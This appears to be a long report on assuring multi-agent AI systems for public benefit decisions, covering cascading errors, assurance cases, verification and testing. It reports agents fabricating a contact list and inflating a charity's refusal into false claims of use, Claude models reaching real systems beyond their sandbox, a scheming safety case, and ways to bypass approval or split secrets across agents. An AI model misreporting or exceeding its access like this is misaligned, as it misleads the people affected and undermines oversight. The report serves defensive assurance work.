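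According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one named after the list. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, and kept searching even after several people told them that the file had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk.

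An organiser also told the agents that one of them had probably made up the sign-ups they believed they had lost, and that all of them had then saved the data to memory (AI Digest, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*). By then, an agent looking for confirmation could find it in its own notes, the other agents' messages and a file name, all of which traced back to the same invention.

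The event went ahead with 23 guests, and the mistake mostly wasted time. In a benefit claim, the same process could start when an intake agent wrongly records that the claimant has returned to work. The fraud-scoring agent copies the statement into its own file, and the drafting agent then cites two sources for it.

The models in that episode are old, but related problems continued after newer ones joined the Village. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reports that the Village's agents, which now number 27, consolidate their memory after every 40 actions and condense it when it grows too long. This process often keeps a conclusion but drops the doubts attached to it. In one episode, agents rejected people's statements that a document did not exist, because the agents' own logs showed they had searched for and discussed it.

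In another of Kozobarich's examples, the agents had built a benefits checker and offered it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, politely declined. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The example shows that a group of agents can produce a serious falsehood without any of them intending to deceive. The Village is not a controlled experiment, however, so it cannot show how common such inflation is.

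### One field, several meanings

Accurate information can also lead to a wrong decision if the receiving agent interprets it differently from the sender. Robodebt's software produced many false debts this way, by treating a correct annual income as evidence of what someone had earned in each fortnight.

In the disability claim, the health service's summary might describe the spinal injury as "stable". To a doctor, this can mean that the spine is unlikely to shift and damage the spinal cord, though the claimant may still be unable to stand for ten minutes. If the drafting agent takes "stable" to mean that the condition is under control, it may draft a refusal. Both agents could pass their own tests, because the health service compares summaries with medical records and the agency compares drafts with summaries, so neither test covers the change of meaning between the two agents.

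Empty fields cause a similar problem. A blank under "other treatment" might mean that the claimant had none, or that the medical-evidence agent had no permission to search the records of the clinic that provided it.

Conventional software often stops with an error message when it receives the wrong kind of input. A language model can usually produce a plausible interpretation and continue, which helps only if the interpretation is right. Cemri and colleagues describe an example in which one agent did not tell its supervising agent what format a system required for usernames. The supervising agent did not ask, and the logins kept failing. A failed login makes the problem visible, but a refusal based on the wrong sense of "stable" looks like any other refusal. No one knows how often agents from different public bodies misread one another, and few of them exchange cases yet.

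### Failures without a faulty agent

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers even when every component works as designed. Suppose the benefits agency sets its intake agent a target for speed, so the agent asks claimants few follow-up questions. The contractor has designed the fraud-scoring agent to treat missing information as a sign of risk, which is reasonable in most of its work. Although each agent works as designed, a quick intake leads to a high fraud score, and the drafting agent recommends a refusal before the claimant has had a chance to supply the missing information.

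In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues warn that agents with individually sensible objectives can produce a bad collective result even within one organisation. The problem is harder to fix when the objectives belong to separate organisations, because an agency cannot simply rewrite its contractor's objectives.

Large numbers of agents can cause trouble just by reacting to the same signal. Suppose the agency announces a rule change and, the next morning, 20,000 claimants' assistants each request a reassessment, which is more than twelve days' normal intake. The agency publishes a longer waiting time, which prompts other assistants to file early, and the queue grows again. Each assistant has served its own claimant sensibly, and testing any one of them would have found nothing wrong.

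*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler loop of this kind with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents took turns to choose four songs from a list of 48, read the lyrics, and decide which to recommend. In the runs where agents could see how many recommendations each song had already received, early recommendations attracted later ones. The group's preferences moved away from those of agents that chose independently, and repeated runs with the same model and songs ended with different winners.

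The design was based on an earlier experiment on people, who also followed the crowd. But in 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved back towards the songs that people preferred when they chose independently. The models did not consistently recover in this way. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list put popular songs first, but groups that herded less did not necessarily correct themselves.

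The human comparison is only approximate, because people listened to songs while the agents read lyrics. Musical taste also has no correct answer that could counteract the group's influence. Even so, an agency should be careful about showing each agent how many others have already flagged a claimant, since that would create a similar feedback loop.

### Fallible people and dependable institutions

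Hospitals and airlines achieve dependable results even though their staff, like agents, make mistakes. Researchers call the best of them high-reliability organisations, and Cemri and colleagues draw on this work to argue that how a group is organised matters as well as the ability of its members. If institutions can achieve this reliability with people, they should be able to achieve at least some of it with agents.

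Many of their methods do carry over. An agency can separate duties, require a check against the original record, and send unusual claims to a specialist. It can also test agents on thousands of old claims before they handle a new one, or keep a complete record of what each received and sent, which would be impractical with staff.

Independence is harder to reproduce. A second doctor has usually trained elsewhere and seen different patients, but a second agent may run on the same model as the first. Kohli estimates that human panels provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the panel of models, although this estimate comes from pooled labels and not from tracking individual people. Using models from different developers may help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from two developers.

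Human organisations also rely on unwritten habits. A caseworker who reads "stable" next to a request for a wheelchair may find it odd and phone the hospital. An agent can do the equivalent only if it has a way to ask and recognises that it should. Professional staff can lose a licence or a job over a careless signature, but an agent has neither, so any penalty has to reach the people and organisations behind it. Human offices are also slow, which limits how many people a bad rule can harm before someone notices.

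Human institutions are not a safe default either. People conformed 32% of the time in the classic experiment, compared with 13.3% for the models Soffer and colleagues tested, though the tasks were different. People also designed Robodebt and kept it running for years.

Better models will reduce many of these problems. If each of the five agents were right 99.9% of the time, the chain would spoil about 2,000 claims a year instead of 38,400. But the remaining errors may overlap more, as Kim and colleagues found among accurate models, so additional checkers would catch fewer of them. A more capable drafting agent would still have to interpret "stable" as the health service does. To find out whether it does, the agency has to test the agents together as well as collect each supplier's results.

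## Assurance cases: arguing that a system is fit for use

The benefits agency needs more than test results to decide whether to use the five agents. Someone has to explain why the results are good enough for this use, what they leave out, and what would make them out of date. Assurance means gathering and checking evidence that a system and its safeguards are fit for a stated use. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by that evidence, that a stated claim about the system is true in a stated setting. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case.

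### Assurance and related activities

One interviewee in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) said that people use "assurance" loosely, for anything from a narrow technical test to a compliance process. The study, from the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London, defines it broadly, covering whether a system does what it should and nothing it shouldn't, fits the values of the organisation using it, and complies with the law. Assurers have to keep checking these things throughout the system's life.

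Four narrower activities supply much of the evidence.

| Activity | Purpose | Example in the benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | To see how the system behaves on chosen inputs | The agency runs old claims through the agents |
| Audit | To check conduct or records against rules | An outsider checks that the contractor used only permitted data |
| Certification | To confirm that a product or organisation meets a published standard | A certifier approves the health service's information security |
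| Impact assessment | To work out in advance who could be harmed, and how | The agency considers claimants who cannot use a computer |

An independent report published by the UK government lists audits, impact assessments and certification among the services that assurance providers offer. A system can get good results from any one of these and still be unfit for use. For example, the health service could hold a security certificate and pass its audit while its agent kept describing a painful spine as "stable".

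### The parts of a case

The international standard on assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, lists claims, context, evidence and inference among their components. Suppose the health service claims that its agent's summaries leave out a decisive record in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. The context limits the claim to adult disability claims and the current version of the agent. The evidence is that doctors compared 5,000 summaries with the full records and found one serious omission. The inference, or argument, is that this evidence supports the claim because the health service chose the summaries at random, the doctors were qualified to judge them, and nobody has changed the agent since.

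A good case also lists reasons for doubt, which specialists call defeaters. For example, the doctors may have searched the same regional database as the agent, so they could not have noticed a record held elsewhere. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which works through a safety case for a coding agent, attaches defeaters to the claims they could undermine. The decision in that example is whether to fund more work, so the case concludes only that, once the planned controls and evidence exist, someone could argue that the agent is safe to deploy.

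A document can have all these parts and still be unconvincing. The 2011 edition of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2011) set minimum requirements for the structure and contents of a case, but not for the quality of the contents.

### From oil platforms to language models

Interest in assurance cases grew after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), by McGeorge and Glomsrud of the Norwegian assurance company DNV, reports that such cases later became common for offshore equipment, medical devices and road vehicles. Engineers in these industries can usually specify what each part should do, list the ways it might fail, and freeze the design after approval.

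In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why safety cases are harder to make for AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Often there is no agreed right answer to measure it against. A supplier may also update the model without the consent of the organisation using it, so the case no longer describes the system in use.

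Their own example comes from a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers who scored tenders. Since nobody knew the "correct" scores, the team claimed only that the new arrangement was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency was 2.8% between a person and the AI and 3.0% between two people.

This is weak support for such a broad claim. Reviewers can be consistent and still be wrong, and a gap of 0.2 percentage points on 200 invented tenders is too small to mean much. The team's tolerance was 5%, well above the human figure, so a noticeably less consistent AI reviewer could also have passed. Comparison with existing practice is sometimes the best option, but it is a weak test when existing practice is bad. For most benefit claims the law provides a right answer, so the agency can set a higher standard than existing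 practice.

### A case for the benefit claim

The agency's top claim might be that no more than 1 in 1,000 claims ends in a wrongful refusal that remains uncorrected after 30 days. With 400,000 claims a year, that allows 400 such refusals. The argument could have three steps:

- The agents draft a wrongful refusal in at most 1% of claims, or 4,000 a year.
- Officers catch at least 80% of these, which leaves 800.
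- The agency corrects at least half of the rest within 30 days, which leaves 400.

The 1% in the first step is the sum of ten allowances of 0.1%, one for each of the first ten rows below.

| Part | What the agency needs to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's assistant | The claimant has confirmed the decisive facts, whatever software entered them | Trials that compare confirmed forms with interviews |
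| Assistant to intake | Garbled fields or hidden instructions do not distort the case | Tests with damaged and hostile submissions |
| Intake agent | It opens every valid claim and asks for missing facts | Old claims with known gaps |
| Intake to medical evidence | The request names every condition and place of treatment on the form | Automatic comparison of form and request |
| Medical-evidence agent | The summary omits nothing decisive | Doctors' comparison with records from all regions |
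| Medical evidence to fraud scoring | A blank field does not count as a sign of fraud | Pairs of cases that differ only in the blank |
| Fraud-scoring agent | Honest claimants do not get high scores | Investigation of randomly chosen claims |
| Fraud scoring to drafting | A high score leads to checks and is never a ground for refusal | Proof or inspection of the software rule |
| Drafting agent | It applies the correct legal test to the facts it receives | Lawyers' review of drafts |
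| All five together | Their interaction causes few wrongful refusals of its own | Old claims run through the whole chain |
| Officer's review | Officers catch 80% of wrongful draft refusals | Realistic bad drafts placed among normal work |
| Appeal route | Half of the remaining errors are put right within 30 days | Follow-up of a random sample of refusals |

Adding the ten allowances is deliberately cautious. The share of claims with at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate shares, however much the errors overlap, so the agency does not need to assume that the agents fail independently.

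The later steps are more fragile. The figure of 800 is right only if officers catch 80% of the bad drafts these agents produce, and a test full of obvious mistakes would overstate how many they catch. The mistaken refusals that officers miss are likely to be the plausible ones, which are also harder for claimants to contest. A formal appeal can take months, so the agency would need a quick internal review first to meet the 30-day limit. It would also have to recheck some refusals that nobody challenges, because counting successful appeals would miss everyone who gave up.

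Whether 400 people a year is acceptable is a political and legal judgement that evidence cannot settle, and the case should name whoever made it. The top claim also leaves out awards that are too low, and refusals that the agency corrects on day 29, after the person has gone a month without income. An average can hide unfairness too, because the agency could meet its target while badly failing one group, for example if most of the 400 had rare spinal injuries. It would therefore need separate limits for the groups most at risk.

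### When the parts have different owners

No single organisation could write this whole case. The health service can examine its own records but not the drafting agent, and the contractor may refuse to reveal how it detects fraud. McGeorge and Glomsrud met the same difficulty when they tried to build one case for the safe navigation of a self-navigating ferry. They found it unworkable because it needed too many steps and dependencies, and because the parties who shared responsibility did not necessarily want to disclose all their details to one another.

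Their solution was to divide the case into modules. The party responsible for each component states a guarantee *G* and the assumptions *A* that it depends on. Together these form a contract, which the component satisfies if *G* holds whenever all of *A* hold. For example, the ferry's motion planner is guaranteed to supply a safe next position if it receives data on every obstacle. A separate component's contract guarantees that data, under its own assumptions about what floats in those waters.

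Assessors can then check each contract by asking whether its guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true. They must also check each connection between contracts by asking whether one party could keep its guarantee while the next party's assumption was false.

In the benefit claim, the health service might guarantee that its summary covers all the records in its region, while the agency might assume that the summary covers all treatment for the injury. The summary would then leave out the claimant's pain clinic, which is in another city, even though both organisations had kept their promises. The health service could widen its search, or the agency could drop the assumption and ask the claimant where else she has been treated. McGeorge and Glomsrud expect the parties to negotiate over such gaps between guarantee and assumption, which is easier when someone has written both down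 in the same terms.

Circular assumptions need particular care. Suppose the intake agent's designers let it pass on incomplete claims because they assume the drafting agent will return them, while the drafting agent's designers assume that intake has already filled the gaps. If an incomplete claim goes through, each team can blame the other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles circular assumptions mathematically and requires the local obligations together to entail the shared safety goal, which a consistent set of contracts can still fail to do.

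#### Who maintains the joined case

The health service in England already splits safety cases between two owners. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that the manufacturer of a health IT system must give its safety case to the organisation that deploys it. That organisation then assesses the risks in its own setting and must act on any "transferred" controls, which are precautions the manufacturer has left to the user.

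This approach works best when one supplier sells to one hospital. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that 11 focus groups in 2025 supported keeping the standards mandatory but found that they did not adequately cover AI, complex interactions between systems, or work across organisations. A consultation on revising them closed in September 2026.

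The benefits agency is the natural choice to maintain the joined case because it signs the decisions. It would need contractual rights to see evidence and to hear about changes before they take effect, as well as a record of which claims depend on which assumptions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes how such a record helps when a payment provider changes its access policy. Engineers can trace the case from that policy to every contract that relies on it. The agency could do the same when the contractor replaces its fraud model. It has no such contractual arrangement with the provider of the claimant's assistant, so the first row of the table depends on the claimant's own confirmation instead of a guarantee.

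### Stricter evidence for worse consequences

A car's brakes need stronger evidence of safety than its radio does. Car makers therefore grade hazards by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the situation, and whether the driver could avoid the harm. Aviation grades software by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar scheme for AI agents, based on a survey of engineering fields such as power grids and vehicles.

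Benefit decisions can be graded in much the same way. Severity is high because a refusal may remove someone's only income, and exposure is wide because there are 400,000 claims a year. The agents differ mainly in how easily people can notice and undo their mistakes. A claimant can spot a misspelt address, but she may never learn that the summary left out her pain clinic. Summarising therefore deserves some of the strictest evidence in this chain, although governments tend to treat it as lower-risk work.

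McGeorge and Glomsrud prefer to assess the strength of each argument directly rather than use fixed grades. Fixed grades rely on past experience of how much rigour is enough, and McGeorge and Glomsrud argue that technology now changes too fast for that experience to be a safe guide. Their approach is reasonable for a team of specialists assessing one ferry. A government with hundreds of AI systems still has to decide which cases the specialists should spend time on, and grades are useful for that as long as nobody treats a grade as proof that the evidence is sufficient.

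### Buying assurance in UK defence and security

Many public bodies cannot do this work alone. Karner and colleagues held 15 interviews with representatives of government and industry between August and October 2025 about assurance in UK national security, defence and policing. Intelligence organisations did most of their assurance in-house, having built up the skills early. Defence had "pockets of excellence" but immature AI assurance overall, and many police organisations were just starting. The police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company.

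Buyers seek outside help because they are short of staff and want independent checks. Interviewees did not want suppliers to assess their own products. However, buyers struggle to judge the quality of assurance firms because there is no established certification for them. Some officials regard assurance as box-ticking, or assume that any product the government buys has already been assured. Firms face vague guidance, short contracts and limited access to secret data and to details of how the system will be used. The study is small and its interviewees are anonymous, so it is better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common they are.

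In January 2026 the government put £10.5 million into a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). More testing capacity may not help with multi-agent systems, however. Karner and colleagues warn that national laboratories focused on individual commercial models may miss the risks of integration, and that model competitions are poorly suited to testing AI inside a larger system.

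### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe. The aircraft's recently completed safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review, described what went wrong in a later speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He said the Ministry of Defence outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, and nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base took part. The parties signed it off during a PowerPoint session with 40% of the risks not properly dealt with, including the fatal one.

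The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and the work became a paperwork exercise. The Review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that rail operators also wrote safety cases to satisfy regulations and that auditors followed paper trails.

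A benefits agency could easily fall into the same habit. If a minister has announced a launch date and the contractor gets paid on acceptance, everyone has a reason to look for evidence that the agents work. Tidy diagrams can make the problem worse. Haddon-Cave warns that when the top box already contains the desired conclusion, people may fill in the boxes beneath it to match.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to discourage people from assuming that a system is safe. They should be short and written in-house, with the front-line staff who know how things go wrong. For the benefit claim, those people would include caseworkers and the advisers who help claimants appeal.

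### Challenge, recorded doubts and live data

People who write a case in-house bring practical knowledge to it but still have an incentive to approve the system, so outsiders should try to find flaws in the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review of a case about Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because this would require both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and tests suggested that the model did not have both.

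The six reviewers looked for counterexamples to the idea that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, without any concealment. The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear which system it was assessing. They judged that the stealth tests moderately supported a claim about the tested tasks but only weakly supported the claim about real deployment.

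The reviewers judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. If it was a research exercise, the gaps are less serious. Even so, outsiders found weaknesses in central steps of the argument with about four person-months of work, which is a modest amount of review for a system that will decide 400,000 claims a year.

They also built "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. A reviewer of the benefit system might argue that it wrongly refuses people whose treatment crosses regional boundaries, then look for such people. The reviewer could then find the missing pain clinic even if every test in the original case had used records from one region.

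An assurance case should permanently record reviewers' doubts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to characterise and manage them. For a safety-critical system, Barrett and colleagues recommend that any doubt left open should have a risk assessment that has been communicated and accepted. The Nimrod's unresolved risks show that listing doubts is not enough. Someone must also have the authority to delay the launch when an important doubt remains.

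Even a sound case will go out of date. Lee and colleagues suggest attaching live performance measures to its claims, each with an acceptable range set in advance. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) finds that the UK government's practice is strongest before launch, and that the main frameworks give much less attention to recording what normal operation looks like at the start or to sharing lessons between departments. Without a record of normal operation, the agency may not notice when the agents' behaviour changes.

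If rechecks of refusals implied 900 lasting errors a year instead of 400, the top claim of the assurance case would be false and the agency could no longer rely on the case. The agency would need to plan for this in advance, because about 1,600 new claims would still arrive every working day and it might no longer employ enough people to decide them without the agents.

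## Testing and formally verifying the whole system

An agency that no longer employs enough people to decide claims cannot easily switch its agents off, so it should look for faults before launch, mainly through testing and formal verification. Testing runs the real system on chosen cases. It can check almost anything, including whether the system was right to refuse a claim, but only on the cases someone tries. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system (a simplified description, not a language model) has a stated property. The proof covers everything the model allows, but it can settle only narrow questions.

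### Checking one property

Suppose the benefits agency wants proof that no group of agents can issue a refusal without an officer's approval. It could use model checking, in which engineers describe the system as a set of states and permitted moves. In one state, for example, the claim is open, the medical summary has arrived and no officer has approved the draft. A program called a model checker then explores every state the system can reach. It reports whether the property always holds and, if it doesn't, usually gives a counterexample, a sequence of moves that breaks it.

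In one possible counterexample, the intake agent asks for a missing form, 30 days pass, the case closes automatically, and the letter service sends a refusal. Nobody intended to bypass the officer. One team wrote the closing rule, and another connected closed cases to the letter service.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in 2002, can state what a group of agents is able to bring about. As Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, explain, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that team A has a collective strategy to enforce the outcome φ. The strategy must work whatever everyone outside the team does. The agency's property then becomes:

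¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ◇ (refusal sent without approval)

Here A is the team of all five agents, ◇ means "at some point", and ¬ means "not". Five agents can form 31 groups, but checking A is enough, because a larger team can enforce anything a smaller one can.

This formula can be true of a system that still allows unapproved refusals. Suppose draft refusals go out automatically if the officer has not responded within 14 days. The agents cannot force a refusal through, because the officer could always return the draft on day 13. The formula is therefore true and the system passes, although unapproved refusals would go out whenever officers fell behind. The agency needs the stronger property that no sequence of permitted moves by anyone leads to an unapproved refusal.

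ATL is more useful for guarantees about what people can do. For example, the agency could check that a claimant and an officer together can always get a refusal reconsidered, whatever the agents do.

### Three limits of model checking

Each added agent multiplies the number of possible system states. Ten agents with ten states each have 10^10 combinations, which a checker could examine in just under three hours at a million per second. Twenty such agents would take more than three million years. Checkers can handle many states at once, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, still names the number of states as a common limitation.

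The five agents handling the claim would have only 100,000 combinations of states if each had ten. But an agent that reads letters has a different possible state for every letter it could receive. Engineers therefore have to replace the text with a few categories, such as "summary received", and the proof then leaves out anything that depends on the wording.

Some versions of the problem are also undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every case correctly. Dima and Ţiplea proved this for ATL when agents see only part of the system and remember everything they have seen. Their proof turns any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, into a system of three agents. Two of the agents can keep the system out of an error state forever if and only if the machine never halts. Since no program can determine whether every Turing machine halts, none can determine in every case what such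 a team can enforce.

*Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) shows that the problem does become decidable if the agents' memory has a fixed limit, though it can still take a great deal of computation. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) identifies decidable cases without that limit, such as systems with hierarchical observation, where each agent sees everything that the agent below it sees. The benefit claim does not have hierarchical observation, because the health service and the contractor each hold data that the other cannot see.

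Undecidability matters less here than it might seem, because the stronger property about refusals concerns which moves are possible, not what a team can achieve with limited knowledge. Given enough time, a checker can decide whether the property holds for any finite description of the system.

The lack of a usable specification is a more serious obstacle. Billions of numbers determine what the drafting agent's language model produces, but nobody can derive from them a workable description of which draft it will write from a given summary. There is also no formal definition of reading a hospital letter correctly. A checker could verify an invented description of the agent, but the result would not apply to the real agent.

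### Verifying the software around the models

The permissions and workflow around the models are ordinary software, so engineers can verify them without predicting what the models will write. One approach in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* treats the language model as an unpredictable component inside a formally described system. The proof must then hold for every permitted action the model's output could trigger. For example, if the letter service rejects every refusal that lacks an officer's approval, hidden instructions in an uploaded letter can't get an unapproved refusal sent, even if they take over the drafting agent.

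*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that performs this kind of check. The tool converts a workflow from any of four common agent frameworks into a diagram of steps and permitted transitions. To check for human approval, it removes every human step and searches for any remaining route from the start to a sensitive action. If it finds one, it can display the route. For the benefit claim, engineers would remove the officer's step and see whether any route still leads from "claim received" to "send refusal".

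The check takes less than a second for diagrams of up to 5,000 steps. In a set of 18 workflows, 55% broke a rule requiring human approval and 27% had structural defects such as dead ends. Xavier and colleagues wrote those workflows themselves to test the tool, so the percentages do not measure how common such defects are in practice.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) questions the value of structural checks because advanced language models seldom make structural mistakes. However, people also write and change workflows, and a manager could deliberately add the 14-day rule to deal with a backlog. The paper's stronger point is that structural checks offer only limited guarantees that a workflow's results are correct. For example, a workflow can send every refusal to an officer and still refuse the wrong people. Robodebt's averaging rule could also have passed a structural check.

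The diagram also has to include every way the system can act. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes workflows in which a separate system handles human approval, so the software coordinating the agents cannot require approval on every route. In its main example, an agent that merges changes into a codebase can bypass the approval step if it holds the credential for merging. The benefits agency should therefore give the credential for sending letters only to the component that checks for approval. It should also record what evidence the officer saw, because a log may record that someone approved a refusal but not what they reviewed.

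Separate checks on each agent can miss an action that several agents complete together. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) gives an example in which one agent supplies the digits 12, another supplies 34, and a third joins them into the secret access code 1234. Each check looks for the complete code, so the first two agents pass. In the benefit claim, the contractor might be entitled to a claimant's name or an anonymous diagnosis, but not to both together. One agent could add the name to a shared file, another could add the diagnosis, and a third could send the file. The agency therefore has to check the complete file at the moment an agent sends it.

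Even widening an agent's permissions can break a workflow. Suppose the medical-evidence agent has one permission to make a single request to the pain clinic and another to make a single request to the hospital, and someone widens the first to cover both places. If the agent contacts the hospital first, the software counts that request against the first permission. The agent can then contact the hospital again but not the clinic. *Agenra* (2026) describes the same problem with permissions to delete files. Its remedy is to prove that every sequence of calls that worked under the old permissions still works under the new ones, and to check that the change allows nothing forbidden.

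Engineers have to repeat such checks as the system changes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about permissions, because agents choose their own routes while permissions and conditions change. Xavier and colleagues warn that their guarantees may no longer hold if software adds an agent or changes a transition while the workflow is running.

Translating tasks into formal terms is another weak point. *FAVA* (2026) uses a language model to turn a task in plain English into structured permissions, which conventional software then checks. The formal guarantee doesn't cover the translation, so if the model misreads the task, the proof could be valid but apply to the wrong permissions.

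The benefits agency can verify its own workflow but not the contractor's or the health service's, so it should enforce its most important rules at points it controls. The agency owns the letter service and can enforce the rule about officer approval there, whatever the other organisations' agents do. It cannot enforce the accuracy of the medical summary in this way, so it has to test it.

### From sandbox to live claims

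In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system in stages. Testers start in a sandbox, a closed environment that cannot affect the outside world, with few agents and few permitted actions. They add more as they gain confidence in the controls. The benefits agency might use four stages:

1. It runs invented claims through its own two agents in a sandbox.
2. It runs closed claims through the whole chain.
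3. It runs the chain on live claims while officers decide them as before, without seeing the drafts.
4. It lets officers use the drafts for 1% of claims, or about 16 per working day.

Closed claims are realistic, but if the intake agent asks a question that nobody asked at the time, the file contains no answer. The original decision may also have been wrong, so someone has to examine each disagreement with it instead of counting it as the agents' error. The third stage uses current claims without putting anyone's income at risk, but only the fourth can show how officers and claimants react to the drafts.

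Reid and colleagues argue in their 2025 report that no single method is enough, because people understand so little about how language models behave. They suggest looking for agreement between simulations, records of real operation, comparisons with a baseline, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail.

The agency should also write down which kinds of claims its tests cover. Al-Refai and colleagues point to a practice from vehicle safety, where engineers define the conditions a system is meant for, detect when it is operating outside them, and switch to a safe fallback. If the tests covered only adults living in the country, a claim from someone abroad should go to a caseworker.

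Engineers also need to test the sandbox itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, including the one containing the fourth incident. A sandbox failure at a benefits agency could be less dramatic, such as posting test refusals to real people. Before each trial, engineers should try to send a letter or reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempts fail.

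### Deliberate faults at the handoffs

A test in which every agent receives clean input will not show how the chain copes with bad input. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults, such as corrupted output, late replies or contradictory results, at the points where agents pass on information. Testers then measure whether the system stops the fault from spreading, recovers from it or makes it worse.

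| Handoff | Deliberate fault | Dangerous response |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's assistant to intake | The date of injury is off by ten years | The case opens with no query to the claimant |
| Intake to medical evidence | The request arrives without the clinic's name | The search covers only the hospital, and the summary appears complete |
| Medical evidence to fraud scoring | The health service's system is unavailable | The missing summary raises the fraud score |
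| Fraud scoring to drafting | Two different scores arrive for one claim | The draft relies on the higher score without comment |
| Medical evidence to drafting | A corrected summary arrives after the draft | The officer receives the old draft |

Plausible faults matter more in testing than obviously broken messages. Ordinary software can reject a date whose month is 14, but a format check won't catch a year entered as 2016 instead of 2026. Testers should also combine faults, since a late reply and a blank field may each be harmless alone but harmful together.

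### Repeated runs

The same claim can get different outcomes in two runs with identical inputs. Suppose the chain wrongly refuses a particular claim in 5% of runs. Testers would need to run that claim 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

However, the agency would learn nothing about other claims from those 59 runs. If it can do only 3,000 runs and wants to estimate the overall error rate, it should run 3,000 different claims once each. It can then repeat the difficult ones to check how consistent the results are.

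### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose all 3,000 decisions are correct. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. For an error rate of 0.1%, that is:

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

An error rate above 0.1% would produce at least one error in more than 95% of such trials. The agency can therefore rule out rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean 400 wrong decisions in 400,000 claims. The true number may be much lower, though the trial cannot show that it is.

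As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate is three divided by the number of error-free trials. To bring the limit down to 40 wrong decisions a year, the agency would need 30,000 trials without an error. A single error in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%, or 630 wrong decisions a year.

The agency's assurance case also allowed 400 wrongful refusals a year that remain uncorrected after 30 days. A trial of 3,000 claims with no such refusals would barely support that limit, and only if every claim went through the officer's review and the 30-day correction period as well as the agents.

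The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and representative. Suppose the testers took 300 real claims and made ten versions of each by changing names and dates. If the versions of a claim always succeeded or failed together, the 3,000 trials would count as only 300 independent ones. The upper limit would then be about 1%, or 4,000 wrong decisions a year.

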